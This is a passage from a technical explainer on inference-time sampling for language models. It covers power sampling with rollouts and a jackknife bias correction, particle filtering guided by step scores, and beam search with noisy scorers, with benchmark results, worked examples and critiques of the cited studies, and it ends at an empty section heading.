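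### The jackknife

The jackknife uses the way the bias depends on M to cancel most of it. Suppose that the average estimate from M rollouts is

π + b₁/M + b₂/M² + …

where b₁ and b₂ are unknown constants. Leaving out one rollout gives an estimate with the same constants but with M − 1 in place of M. The procedure leaves out each rollout in turn, recalculates the probability each time, and combines the results:

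π̂_JK = M·π̂ − ((M − 1)/M) · Σ π̂₋ₛ

Here π̂ is the estimate from all M rollouts, and π̂₋ₛ is the estimate without rollout s, for s from 1 to M. On average, the b₁ terms cancel, and the b₂ terms leave b₂/M − b₂/(M − 1), which equals −b₂/(M(M − 1)). The remaining bias is therefore of order 1/M². The correction reuses the existing rollouts, so the model doesn't have to generate any more text.

This argument requires the later terms in the series to be small. With two rollouts in the 2+2 problem they are not, and the jackknife increases the bias. The plain ratio is only 0.0004 below the exact answer, but the correction extrapolates the improvement from one rollout to two as a steady trend and overshoots the exact answer by 0.0060. With eight rollouts the correction helps, although the plain ratio's bias is already less than 0.0002.

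The estimate may be much worse on real text, because it raises the probability of each ending to the power α − 1. With α = 4, a rollout that is 100 times as probable as another gets a million times the weight. Rollouts of a few hundred tokens could plausibly differ in probability by far more than that, so a single one could easily dominate the average. Ji and colleagues also derive the constant in front of 1/M for the worst case, where every ending is equally likely. It grows exponentially with the remaining length of the text, and they describe it as potentially quite loose. The theory establishes how fast the bias eventually shrinks, but not that eight rollouts are enough.

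A dominant rollout can also make the jackknife return impossible probabilities. Suppose that a search compares options A and B with eight rollouts each, and that one rollout from A carries nearly all the weight. The plain estimate of A's probability is then close to 1, as are seven of its eight leave-one-out estimates. The eighth omits the dominant rollout, which puts B far ahead, so it is close to 0. The jackknife therefore gives A a probability of about 8 × 1 − 7 × (7/8) = 1.875, which leaves about −0.875 for B.

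Ji and colleagues acknowledge that negative values can occur, but they saw none in their experiments. This suggests that a single rollout seldom decided the ranking in this way. If a negative value did appear, they would resample the rollouts responsible, which would keep the search running. But which rollouts were kept would then depend on their results, and this can introduce a new bias.

### Horizon error and fresh rollouts

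The jackknife does not correct the error caused by stopping rollouts early. In the 2+2 problem, stopping one token after the opening made a search for correct answers favour GUESS, but it makes power sampling overrate PLAN. Every rollout from PLAN reaches CALC, which has probability 1, so the estimated ζ for PLAN is 1 instead of 0.815. The estimate for GUESS is unaffected because its answer is the next token. PLAN's probability rises to about 0.60, an error of 0.05, which is seven times the bias from using only one full rollout per option.

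*CANVAS* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) separates this horizon error from sampling error. Its system generates SVG files, which describe pictures in code, by choosing one drawn element at a time. It combines the model's power-sharpened probability with a score for how well the rendered picture matches the request. The exact future value is the average over rollouts of one factor for the part before the cutoff times a second factor for everything after it. Stopping early replaces the second factor with 1, so the error in an option's value is at most the average over rollouts of the first factor times the second factor's distance from 1. More rollouts reduce the sampling error around the truncated value, but only a longer horizon brings that value closer to the exact one.

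In long text, the multiplier is usually far from 1 because it includes the probabilities of hundreds of later tokens. If it is the same for every option, it cancels when the search divides by the total, so the error comes from differences between options. For example, a horizon of 192 tokens counts all of a 100-token ending but less than a tenth of a 2,000-token one. Since each extra token can only lower the probability, the cutoff tends to favour options with long endings compared with the exact power distribution.

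Longer horizons have not clearly helped in practice. Ji and colleagues tried horizons from 48 to 768 tokens on MATH500 with the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy was 74.8% at both extremes and peaked at 76.2% with 384 tokens, a difference of seven problems. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, looking one drawn element ahead gave the best result on six of twelve quality measures and took about 18 seconds per picture. Rolling out to the end of the file was best on one measure and took about 228 seconds. A longer rollout includes more of the future, which reduces the horizon error, but its weight also varies more. With a small sample, the added noise may offset that reduction.

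Wu and colleagues also avoid a bias that can arise when the number of rollouts depends on earlier results. Suppose an option succeeds half the time, and the search runs a second rollout only when the first one fails. The estimated success rate then averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625 instead of 0.5. Each rollout is a fair sample, but the estimate is too high because an initial success is never averaged with a later failure.

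CANVAS prevents this by running a few pilot rollouts from every option to measure how variable they are and how much computation they take. It uses these measurements to set how many more rollouts each option gets, giving more to options that are uncertain, influential in the decision and quick to evaluate. It then discards the pilot results and estimates each value from fresh rollouts alone. This makes each truncated value unbiased, but the estimates use fewer samples than were drawn.

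CANVAS still divides by a noisy total, so it subtracts an estimate of the resulting bias, calculated from the variances and covariances of the weights. If this correction produces a negative probability, CANVAS uses the uncorrected estimates. Ji and colleagues' jackknife takes the list of options as given and corrects for having few rollouts per option. Wu and colleagues' correction in CANVAS also accounts for the options themselves being a small random sample of all possible next elements. Its guarantee applies as both the number of options and the number of rollouts grow, so, like the jackknife's, it does not cover very small samples.

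### Results on mathematics, code and science questions

Running rollouts before every token would take too long, so in their experiments Ji and colleagues choose a block of 192 tokens at a time. The model generates several candidate blocks, and the search keeps the eight to which the model assigns the highest probability. It then runs eight rollouts of up to 192 tokens from each and draws one block using the jackknife probabilities. Keeping only eight blocks is another approximation that more rollouts cannot correct.

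The experiments used three models with about seven billion parameters each on MATH500, HumanEval (164 Python programming tasks) and GPQA-Diamond (198 difficult multiple-choice science questions). The comparisons include Karan and Du's MCMC sampler and versions of the models trained on mathematics problems with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The table shows the percentage of questions each method got right with one answer per question.

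| Model | Test | Low temperature | MCMC | Rollouts, no jackknife | Rollouts with jackknife | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 65.0 | 70.8 | 74.0 |
| | HumanEval | 52.4 | 62.2 | 67.7 | 75.6 | 56.1 |
| | GPQA | 30.3 | 31.8 | 31.8 | 34.9 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 74.4 | 75.8 | 78.5 |
| | HumanEval | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.0 | 60.4 | 53.7 |
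| | GPQA | 35.3 | 38.9 | 35.3 | 40.9 | 39.9 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | MATH500 | 36.6 | 42.4 | 41.6 | 46.4 | 49.2 |
| | HumanEval | 42.7 | 47.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 52.4 |
| | GPQA | 43.0 | 34.5 | 33.8 | 36.4 | 33.3 |

With the jackknife, the rollout method beat MCMC in all nine comparisons. GRPO did better on MATH500 with every model, as expected given its training on mathematics, but the rollout method beat GRPO in four of the six comparisons on the other two tests. A simpler method, taking a majority vote over 16 ordinary answers, solved 78.9% of MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, more than either power sampling or GRPO.

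The rollout method was also much faster than MCMC. Where MCMC was slowest, it took 2.5 minutes per problem, compared with 0.22 for rollouts. Rollouts are faster because a graphics processor can run many of them at once, whereas MCMC revisions have to happen in sequence. However, the rollout method doesn't save computation. With these settings, each block of 192 tokens can require 64 rollouts of the same length, so the method may generate more than 64 tokens for every one it keeps. Karan and Du estimate that their MCMC sampler uses about 8.8 times as much computation as ordinary sampling on MATH500.

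Removing the jackknife correction lowered accuracy by 4.29 percentage points on average. Accuracy fell in eight of the nine comparisons and did not change in the other. Without the correction, the rollout method beat MCMC only twice, so nearly all of its accuracy advantage depends on the correction. Single comparisons are noisy, and even the largest gap, 7.9 points on HumanEval, amounts to 13 tasks. The average is more convincing because its standard error is about 1.5 points if the nine comparisons are treated as independent, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

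It is less clear that the gain comes from removing bias. In the 2+2 problem with eight rollouts, the jackknife changes PLAN's average probability by about 0.0001, and a correction that small could not raise accuracy by four points. Either the weights vary much more in real text, which is plausible, or the correction helps for some other reason. The ablation measured accuracy but not how closely the output followed the power distribution. Running the uncorrected method with many more rollouts would be a good test, because the gap should close if finite-sample bias is the cause. Ji and colleagues do not report that experiment.

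The comparison with MCMC raises a similar problem. Both methods aim to sample from the power distribution, so if both succeeded, their accuracies would differ only by chance. But on HumanEval with the larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, the rollout method scored 79.3% and MCMC scored 56.7%. At least one of them must be far from the power distribution, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone.

### Whether likely answers are correct

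Power sampling favours texts to which the model assigns high probability, whether or not they are true. In the 2+2 problem, suppose that PLAN leads to the wrong answer 95% of the time and the right one 5% of the time. Its ζ is still 0.95⁴ + 0.05⁴, so its probability under the power distribution is still 0.548, although its value has fallen from 0.95 to 0.05. PLAN would then be an exploitative continuation, and neither more rollouts nor the jackknife would help, because they would only bring the search closer to the power distribution, which is a bad target in this case.

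*When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) gives the exact condition for sharpening to improve accuracy. As α increases, the average of any feature of the text changes at a rate equal to the covariance, under the current power distribution, between that feature and the text's log-probability. If the feature is correctness, a small increase in α raises accuracy only when correct answers to the question tend to be more probable than wrong ones.

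They tested for this relationship in three model families on six benchmarks, using eight decoding methods, including Ji and colleagues' rollout method. Across questions in the same benchmark, more probable answers were usually more likely to be correct, most strongly on MATH500. This can happen simply because easy questions get answers that are both probable and right. Power sampling has to choose between texts for a single question, where the relationship mostly disappeared. Among 32 answers to the same question, the correlation between probability and correctness averaged about zero, and MATH500 was the only benchmark with a positive average.

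The same-question result is limited because the answers came from low-temperature sampling, which already excludes most improbable text. A correlation is harder to detect when all the answers have fairly similar probabilities, so a wider range might have shown a stronger one. The correlation also tended to be higher on questions that the model usually got right, which would make power sampling most useful where the model already does well and least useful where it is confidently wrong.

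Zenn and Geiping also found that power sampling reliably produced more probable texts, but not always more accurate ones. No method consistently beat low-temperature sampling across their benchmarks, even with the best settings chosen afterwards. Ji and colleagues' method, however, beat low-temperature sampling in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, DeepSeek-Math-7B scored 36.4% on GPQA with power sampling and 43.0% with low-temperature sampling. The two papers agree most on mathematics, and power sampling's benefits on other tasks seem to depend heavily on the model and the test.

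Ji and colleagues' experiments therefore test the jackknife with a proxy reward that the model can compute exactly for any finished text, rather than with a reward model, whose systematic errors the jackknife would not correct.

CANVAS uses an outside score for the rendered picture as well as the model's likelihood, and Wu and colleagues compared it with power sampling based on likelihood alone. The likelihood-only version improved eight of the twelve quality measures over ordinary decoding but worsened the other four, including a score trained to predict human preferences. Adding the picture score improved eleven of the twelve measures compared with likelihood alone. Wu and colleagues keep the model's likelihood in the target partly because a search that maximised the picture score alone could exploit the evaluator's errors.

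## Particle filtering guided by step scores

Ji and colleagues' method chooses each block of text before generating the next, so rollouts are its only source of information about what might follow a block. Particle filtering, a form of sequential Monte Carlo, can postpone part of that choice because it extends several partial texts in parallel.

### Extend, weight, resample

The algorithm starts with N particles, all of them empty texts with equal weights. It then repeats three operations until every text is finished:

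1. *Extend.* The model samples a next step for each particle.
2. *Weight.* The filter multiplies each particle's weight by V̂(new text)/V̂(old text), where V̂ is the scorer's estimate of a partial text's value.
3. *Resample.* The filter draws N particles from the current ones, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and gives every copy the average of the old weights.

Because the factors are ratios, the intermediate scores cancel. If a text's score goes from 0.5 to 0.6 to 0.9, its weight is multiplied by 1.2 and then by 1.5, which together equal 0.9/0.5. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general version in which another distribution proposes the steps and an extra factor in the weight corrects for the difference.

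Suppose four particles, A to D, have weights of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 after their first step. The weights add up to 2, so the normalised weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The effective sample size is 1/(0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 3.33.

The simplest way to resample is to make four independent draws, but this adds a lot of luck. A has the highest weight, yet it disappears 13% of the time. *Systematic resampling* is steadier. It lays the particles end to end along a line from 0 to 1, gives each a length equal to its normalised weight, and picks the particles at four evenly spaced points after one random start. If the points fall at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, the result is:

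| Particle | Normalised weight | Expected copies | Copies drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| B | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |

D is now permanently gone, and the remaining particles each have a weight of 0.5. The two copies of A start out identical but usually diverge when the model samples a new step for each. Because resampling always risks losing a useful particle, many filters resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, such as half of N. Under that rule, all four original particles would have continued here with unequal weights.

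### The bias from a finite number of particles

The average weight is a useful estimate of the *normalising constant*, the total that probability times reward must be divided by to give a distribution. In the 2+2 problem, suppose the particles are openings sampled from the model and their weights are the exact values, 0.95 for PLAN and 0.55 for GUESS. The normalising constant is then 0.71, the model's overall chance of answering correctly. The estimate is unbiased for any number of particles, even one, and Chan and colleagues note that it stays unbiased when the filter resamples.

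The distribution of the filter's output, however, is biased. The target gives PLAN a probability of 0.4 × 0.95/0.71 = 0.535. A filter that samples N openings and then draws one in proportion to its weight chooses PLAN less often than that:

| Particles | Probability of PLAN |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.464 |
| 4 | 0.500 |
| 16 | 0.526 |
| Exact target | 0.535 |

A single particle always has a normalised weight of 1, so the score has no effect and the filter chooses PLAN exactly as often as the model does. Adding particles moves the output towards the target, and the remaining bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of particles. As in power sampling, the bias comes from dividing by a noisy total. With few particles, the filter favours the shortcut here even though every weight is exact, because the model favours it and the weighting only partly corrects this.

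Reducing this bias helps only if the target distribution is good. Chan and colleagues used particle filtering to combine two language models, or two prompts for the same model. When the target favoured texts that were probable under both, closer approximations to it were mostly associated with higher accuracy. When the target was the average or the maximum of the two probabilities, this correlation was weak and mostly negative.

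### Why the ideal weight is the expected future reward

*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) describes the weighting function that gives partial texts the right distribution at every step. The function is the average final reward over the model's possible completions, which is the value when the target multiplies probability by reward. When the target multiplies probability by exp(r/β) instead, the function is exp(V/β), where V is the soft value.

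Markovic-Voronov and colleagues prove a related result about prediction error. Let W be the weight that a text will have when it is complete, and W_t the weight based only on the text so far. Let L_t be the average factor by which the rest of the text will change that weight. The best prediction of W from the partial text is W_t × L_t, because this is the average of W given what the filter has seen. A prefix-only filter sets L_t to 1, which adds an average squared error of

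E[W_t²(L_t − 1)²]

A filter that estimates L_t from J rollouts instead adds an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/J.

Exact lookahead is ideal, but the 2+2 problem shows that noisy lookahead with small J can be worse than none. The final weight is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and before the answer appears, both openings have W_t = 1. Using W_t alone adds an error of 0.123, while one rollout adds 0.168 and two add 0.084. This comparison overstates the benefit of lookahead, because resampling depends only on relative weights. Multiplying both values of W_t by 0.71 would not change any draw, but it would cut their added error to 0.038, and lookahead would then need five rollouts to do better.

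The system that Markovic-Voronov and colleagues tested uses lookahead only to replace weak duplicates, not in its ordinary weights. A replacement restores some variety, but it changes only the latest block, so a mistake that all the surviving particles share from an earlier block stays in place. (Backtracking is another way to undo such mistakes.)

On 82 HumanEval programming tasks, the version without lookahead or replacement stopped improving at 16 particles, where it solved about 73%. The full system kept improving and reached 94%, using about 144,000 tokens per problem. The search could run unit tests while it wrote the program, so these results are weak evidence of how well it would do with a PRM.

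### Sampling instead of maximising

A search could also keep only its highest-weighted particles instead of sampling them in proportion to weight. Puri and colleagues argued against this in 2025, when they applied particle filtering to mathematical reasoning. Maximising favours whatever the scorer rates highest, including partial solutions it badly overrates, whereas sampling can also keep particles with lower scores.

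In the earlier example, where the top-scored 5% of outputs are fluent nonsense, taking the top-scored of 32 candidates gave an average quality of 0.18, and larger pools do worse. Drawing from a large pool in proportion to score picks nonsense only about 10% of the time and gives an average quality of 0.57. That is slightly below the 0.62 from taking the best of four, but it doesn't fall sharply as the pool grows.

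The protection weakens as the weights become more extreme. If the weight is multiplied by the same score at each of twenty steps, it becomes the score to the twentieth power, and 66% of the draws are nonsense. A sampler with weights this extreme behaves much like a maximiser.

### When a few particles take over

*Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (Giannone, Xu et al., 2025) found that particle filters guided by PRMs often have this problem. The filter it studies weights particles in proportion to exp(score) at every step instead of using the ratio described above, so a feature that the PRM overrates can repeatedly raise a particle's chances of survival.

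One study compared a PRM's scores for 1,000-token partial solutions to 128 MATH500 problems with how often the model went on to reach the right answer. The scores were consistently too high, and a weaker PRM overestimated by even more. Early steps usually contain little evidence about the final answer, so their scores should be conservative and similar to one another.

If every particle were overrated equally, the errors would cancel out, so the damage comes from scores that are uneven as well as too high. Giannone and colleagues give the example of four particles with normalised weights of 0.96, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01. The effective sample size is 1.08, and four independent draws all pick the first particle 85% of the time. Scores between 0 and 1 couldn't produce this gap in one round if they were exponentiated directly, because the largest possible ratio between two weights would be about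 2.7. On a log-odds scale, however, a score of 0.99 gets 99 times the weight of a score of 0.5.

This loss of variety is called *particle impoverishment*. If one of the three dropped texts would have led to the right answer, the filter can't recover it later, because no copy is left to score. Every later particle continues the first text, so even if the four particles come to differ, they share any mistake that text already contained.

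Giannone and colleagues also found that runs with a higher effective sample size solved more problems. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because easy problems might produce both similar scores and correct answers.

### Flatter weights and one-step lookahead

Their method, *entropic particle filtering*, has two parts. *Entropic annealing* flattens the weights when diversity is low by dividing the scores by a temperature before exponentiating them:

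temperature = (N/ESS) × (1 − t/T)

Here ESS is the effective sample size, t is the current step and T is the maximum number of steps. Despite its name, this schedule uses ESS rather than entropy because the researchers found that ESS responded more directly to impoverishment. They apply the schedule only in the first half of the steps, and only when ESS is at most half of N, so the temperature is never below 1.

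The other part, *look-ahead modulation*, samples one more step from each particle, scores that step with the PRM, multiplies the particle's weight by the score, and then discards the step. The table shows both parts applied to the four uneven weights at the start of a solution, with invented scores for the extra steps.

| Particle | Original weight | After annealing | Score of extra step | After lookahead |
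|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.3 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.18 |

Annealing raises the effective sample size from 1.08 to 2.89, and lookahead raises it to 3.71. Annealing uses no information about which particle is right, so it would flatten the weights just as much if the PRM's strong preference for the first particle were justified. It relies on the assumption that early confidence is usually misplaced, which the comparison on MATH500 supports. Lookahead adds information, but only from one sampled step, which the same PRM scores.

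### Results on competition mathematics

The main tests were the 2024 and 2025 exams of AIME, an American mathematics competition, each with 30 problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over filters with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 particles.

| Model | AIME | Plain filter | Annealing | Annealing and lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2024 | 9.0 | 11.2 | – |
| | 2025 | 4.5 | 7.3 | – |
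| Qwen2.5-7B | 2024 | 21.6 | 21.0 | – |
| | 2025 | 19.8 | 25.1 | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2024 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 13.5 |
| | 2025 | 16.4 | 18.4 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2024 | 20.4 | 25.0 | 25.6 |
| | 2025 | 18.6 | 20.8 | 23.0 |

Annealing raised scores in six of the eight comparisons, and the average gain across all eight was 2.2 points. The largest gain, from 19.8% to 25.1%, amounts to between one and two problems. The same model did not improve on the 2024 test. Averaging over five runs reduces the random variation from sampling, but it doesn't make up for having only 30 problems per test.

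The data may also contain an error. The annealing scores for Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2025 are identical, at all five particle counts, to those for Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2024. This could be a coincidence or a copying mistake. These two rows contain the largest gains in the table, and without them the average gain from annealing is 1.3 points.

Adding lookahead to annealing raised accuracy in all four comparisons, by between 0.6 and 2.2 points. Lookahead didn't add much computation, because the filter used it in only 10 to 12% of steps. In a timing test with 32 particles, however, annealing took 37% longer than a plain filter, and annealing with lookahead took 53% longer. Comparing methods at equal particle counts therefore gives the new ones more computing time.

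In Giannone and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-1.5B on AIME 2024, annealing was worse than the plain filter with two or four particles, equal with eight, and better with 16 and 32. This contradicts their claim that annealing's advantage is greatest with few particles, as one would expect if impoverishment were the problem. The token limit may matter more. On AIME 2025 with Qwen3-1.7B, the plain filter scored 20.0% and annealing 18.9% when answers could use 4,000 tokens. With 12,000 tokens, the scores were 26.6% and 38.9%. The plain filter tended to settle on shorter answers, so it had less use for the extra tokens.

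The filter samples during the search but then submits the finished answer that the PRM scores highest, so these experiments don't cleanly compare sampling with maximising. Giannone and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can reduce the effects of overconfidence but can't correct a scorer that is consistently wrong. If a PRM gives the same false step the highest score every time, flatter weights only delay the point at which particles containing that step replace the others, and looking one step ahead may well reinforce the error.

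### How accurate the scorer has to be

Zhu and Lu ask how much scorer error a particle filter can tolerate. They compare the score of a partial text with the average score after the model generates one more step. For exact values, the two are equal. The *Bellman error* ε is the smallest number for which neither is ever more than 1 + ε times the other. A PRM has this kind of error when its early scores are too high and later scores correct them. For example, if it scores a partial text at 0.9 and the scores one step later average 0.6, they differ by a factor of 1.5, so ε is at least 0.5.

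In the worst case, any search that can only sample from the model and query the scorer needs time that grows at least as fast as (1 + ε)^(2T/3), where T is the number of steps, to get reasonably close to the target. This applies to every such search, so a cleverer resampling rule can't avoid it. On the positive side, Zhu and Lu prove that the following number of particles is enough to bring the output distribution within a distance δ of the target:

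N = L⁶ · T · (1 + ε)^(6(T−1)) / (2δ)

L is the largest factor by which the score can change in one step. The term (1 + ε)^(6(T−1)) grows exponentially with the solution length T if ε stays fixed, but it stays bounded if ε shrinks in proportion to 1/T. A solution twice as long therefore needs a scorer with about half the error per step.

For a solution with 20 steps, L = 2 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives 6,400 particles for a perfect scorer, about 20,000 for ε = 0.01 and about 1.7 million for ε = 0.05. Practical filters use between 2 and 64. The formula gives a number that is sufficient in the worst case, so smaller filters may still work, but without a guarantee. It also doesn't cover pass/fail rewards directly, because a score that drops to zero makes L infinite. When a PRM also supplies the final score, getting close to the target means favoring solutions that the PRM scores highly, which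 may not be correct.

### Particles weighted by the model's own probability

Particle filters can also sample from the power distribution. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) do this without rollouts in *Power-SMC*. Their filter samples each token at temperature 1/α and multiplies the particle's weight by Σ p(v)^α, summed over every possible next token v. They prove that 1/α is the only temperature at which the new weight doesn't depend on which token the filter drew. The weights still differ between texts, because the factor is larger where the model is more certain of its next token.

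In the 2+2 problem with α = 4, each particle starts with PLAN 16.5% of the time, just as in low-temperature sampling. When the particles reach the answer, their weights gain the same future factors that Ji and colleagues estimate with rollouts (0.815 for PLAN and 0.133 for GUESS). The filter gets these factors exactly and without extra samples, but only after writing the answers, and only if a particle that began with PLAN remains. The chance that no particle starts with PLAN is 49% with four particles and 6% with 16.

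Azizi and colleagues use 64 particles, of which about 14 typically leave descendants after a resampling step. To avoid losing variety too early, they raise α gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens. This resembles entropic annealing, except that the filter adds back the missing part of the weight as α rises, so the final target doesn't change. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gradual rise improved accuracy from 74.0% to 76.2%. Turning off resampling lowered it to 72.6%, so losing some variety was better than keeping every particle to the end.

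On the same test, Azizi and colleagues report an average of 76.1% for their filter, slightly higher than for MCMC or Ji and colleagues' rollouts. The filter took about 1.5 times as long as ordinary decoding, compared with 18 times for MCMC. On programming tasks, the comparison with rollouts is less reliable because the rollout score comes from Ji and colleagues' paper, whose evaluation must differ in some important way. Ordinary decoding with Qwen2.5-7B solves 32.9% of HumanEval in that paper but 64.0% in Azizi and colleagues' own tests.

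Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Knows, the Decoder Finds*, combine the two approaches. Their particle filter also targets the power distribution, but when it resamples, it multiplies each particle's weight by the square root of an estimate of that particle's future factor. They get this estimate either from two short rollouts or from a small network trained to predict rollout results. Lookahead therefore affects which texts the filter keeps but not how the model extends them. The table shows the percentage of questions solved with at most 32 particles.

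| Model | Test | No lookahead | Rollouts | Trained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 74.4 | 78.2 | 76.4 |
| | HumanEval | 62.2 | 61.6 | 64.0 |
| | GPQA | 32.3 | 42.9 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 72.6 | 73.6 | 73.4 |
| | HumanEval | 56.1 | 61.0 | 62.8 |
| | GPQA | 35.4 | 37.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | MATH500 | 45.4 | 46.2 | 45.6 |
| | HumanEval | 51.2 | 51.2 | 53.7 |
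| | GPQA | 33.3 | 32.3 | 32.3 |

Rollouts raised accuracy in six of the nine comparisons and the trained predictor in eight. Both gained about 2.4 points on average, but nearly half of the rollouts' total gain came from one GPQA result, and their median gain was only 1.0 point. This is a better test of lookahead than Markovic-Voronov and colleagues' comparison because nothing else about the filter changes. The results are still noisy because Nguyen and colleagues used a single random seed. Their table also reports the highest-scoring valid run for each method at this particle limit, which can inflate the scores through the same selection bias that affects search.

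They also prove that the filter's error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of particles, and that a good enough estimate of the future reduces the number required. The guarantee is too loose to explain results at this scale. For the first token of the 2+2 problem, with 32 particles and no lookahead, the bound on the error in PLAN's probability is 1.28, but no probability can be wrong by more than 1. DeepSeek-Math-7B's lack of improvement on GPQA may be due to its short answers. Half were no longer than 27 characters, which left the filter little chance to resample before the text ended.

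## Beam search with a noisy scorer

Beam search always keeps the partial texts with the highest scores, so it depends more on the scorer than a particle filter does. A particle filter draws its survivors at random, so a partial text with a middling score can still be kept.

Step-level beam search builds solutions one reasoning step at a time, with each step usually about a paragraph long. A beam of *width* k holds k partial solutions. The model writes k possible next steps for each one, the scorer rates all k² candidates, and the search keeps the top k. At width 4, the search keeps 4 of 16 candidates at every step. At the end, it submits the finished solution with the highest score. At width 1, the model writes one step after another, and the scorer has no influence.

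Beam search can't return to a partial solution after dropping it, which can do harm even when the scores contain no noise. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that beam search would find the best text at any width if each score were the best reward still reachable. But if each score is the exact average of exp(r/β) over all endings, an opening with one excellent ending can score lower than many openings with decent ones. In their example, the width needed to keep the best opening grows exponentially with the length of the text. For a text of 40 tokens, every width up to 524,288 fails.

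### A limit on useful width

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, by Gal Dalal and colleagues, gives a formula for how wide the beam should be when the scorer is noisy. Each candidate's score is its true quality plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. One of the n candidates is correct, and its quality exceeds that of the n − 1 wrong ones by Δ. The highest score among the wrong candidates is inflated by about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)), while the correct candidate has only one score and gets no such lift on average. The quality gap outweighs the inflation only if

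Δ > σ√(2 ln(n − 1))

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the largest useful pool:

n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

The largest useful width is the square root of n̂, rounded down. Because of the exponential, a modest improvement in the scorer makes a large difference. The table uses a quality gap of 0.3 and two noise levels. Its last two columns give the exact probabilities for a pool of 16 under the same assumptions.

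| Noise (σ) | Useful pool | Useful width | Correct candidate ranks first | Correct candidate ranks in top four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 | 1 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.125 | 19 | 4 | 72% | 94% |
| Random choice | – | – | 6% | 25% |

With the noisier scorer, 16 candidates are far more than the formula recommends, but the search still ranks the correct one first five times as often as a random choice would. The formula gives the pool size at which the best wrong score equals the correct score on average, and search can still be better than no search in larger pools.

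It also puts that point too early, because √(2 ln(n − 1)) overstates the inflation in small pools. With the exact averages, the two useful pool sizes are about 6 and 75 instead of 3 and 19.

The assumption that exactly one candidate is correct matters more. If instead each step the model writes has a 10% chance of being correct, the noisier scorer ranks a correct step first 22% of the time in a pool of four and 40% in a pool of 16.

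Dalal and colleagues therefore describe the predicted width as a lower limit on the safe width. They also prove an upper bound on the probability that a wrong candidate ranks first, but it is loose. For the less noisy scorer and 16 candidates, the bound is about 83%, while the true probability is 28%.

### Perplexity and a PRM compared

The experiment used MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects spanning mathematics, science, medicine and logic. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered them at beam widths 1 to 4, guided by one of two scorers. One was *perplexity*, which measures how improbable a text is per token under a model. Each model scored its own partial solutions, and more predictable text scored higher. The other was Math-Shepherd, a 7-billion-parameter PRM, which gave the probability that the latest step was correct. The table shows the percentage of questions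 answered correctly, with standard errors across subjects and three random seeds.

| Scorer | Model | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 ± 1.0 | 71.1 ± 1.0 | 71.2 ± 1.1 | 71.4 ± 1.5 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 ± 1.3 | 58.4 ± 1.5 | 58.5 ± 2.1 | 54.3 ± 3.4 |
| | Mistral-7B | 42.4 ± 1.6 | 42.0 ± 1.7 | 41.0 ± 2.1 | 38.5 ± 2.7 |
| PRM | Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 ± 1.2 | 73.8 ± 1.3 | 73.9 ± 1.4 | 75.1 ± 1.3 |
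| | Llama-3.1-8B | 59.2 ± 1.7 | 63.4 ± 1.8 | 64.7 ± 1.8 | 65.4 ± 2.4 |
| | Mistral-7B | 42.3 ± 2.7 | 50.8 ± 3.3 | 47.9 ± 3.6 | 51.2 ± 3.7 |

Widening the beam from 1 to 4 changed accuracy by +0.1, −5.4 and −3.9 points with perplexity scoring, and by +3.4, +6.2 and +8.9 points with the PRM. At width 4, accuracy with the PRM was 11 points higher than with perplexity scoring for Llama and nearly 13 points higher for Mistral.

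The losses are less certain than the gains. If we treat the errors at widths 1 and 4 as independent, Llama's loss is about 1.5 standard errors and Mistral's about 1.2, so chance could explain either. Each of the PRM's gains is about two standard errors, and their average over the three models is about three standard errors. This check is rough because the standard errors include differences between subjects that affect every width. Comparing the widths question by question would be more precise.

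Dalal and colleagues write that their formula correctly predicts these results, but they didn't measure Δ or σ for either scorer. They infer from perplexity's flat and falling scores that its useful pool is about two, and from the PRM's rising scores that its useful pool is at least 16, which would require Δ to be about 2.33 times σ. Some ratio of Δ to σ would fit almost any pattern of this kind. A real test would estimate the ratio from labelled solutions, as they suggest doing in practice, and then predict the best width before running the search.

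They also did not find the width at which the PRM starts to do harm. All three models did best at width 4, the widest tested. At that width, one subject with one seed took about a week on an A100 graphics processor.

### Whether noise explains the losses

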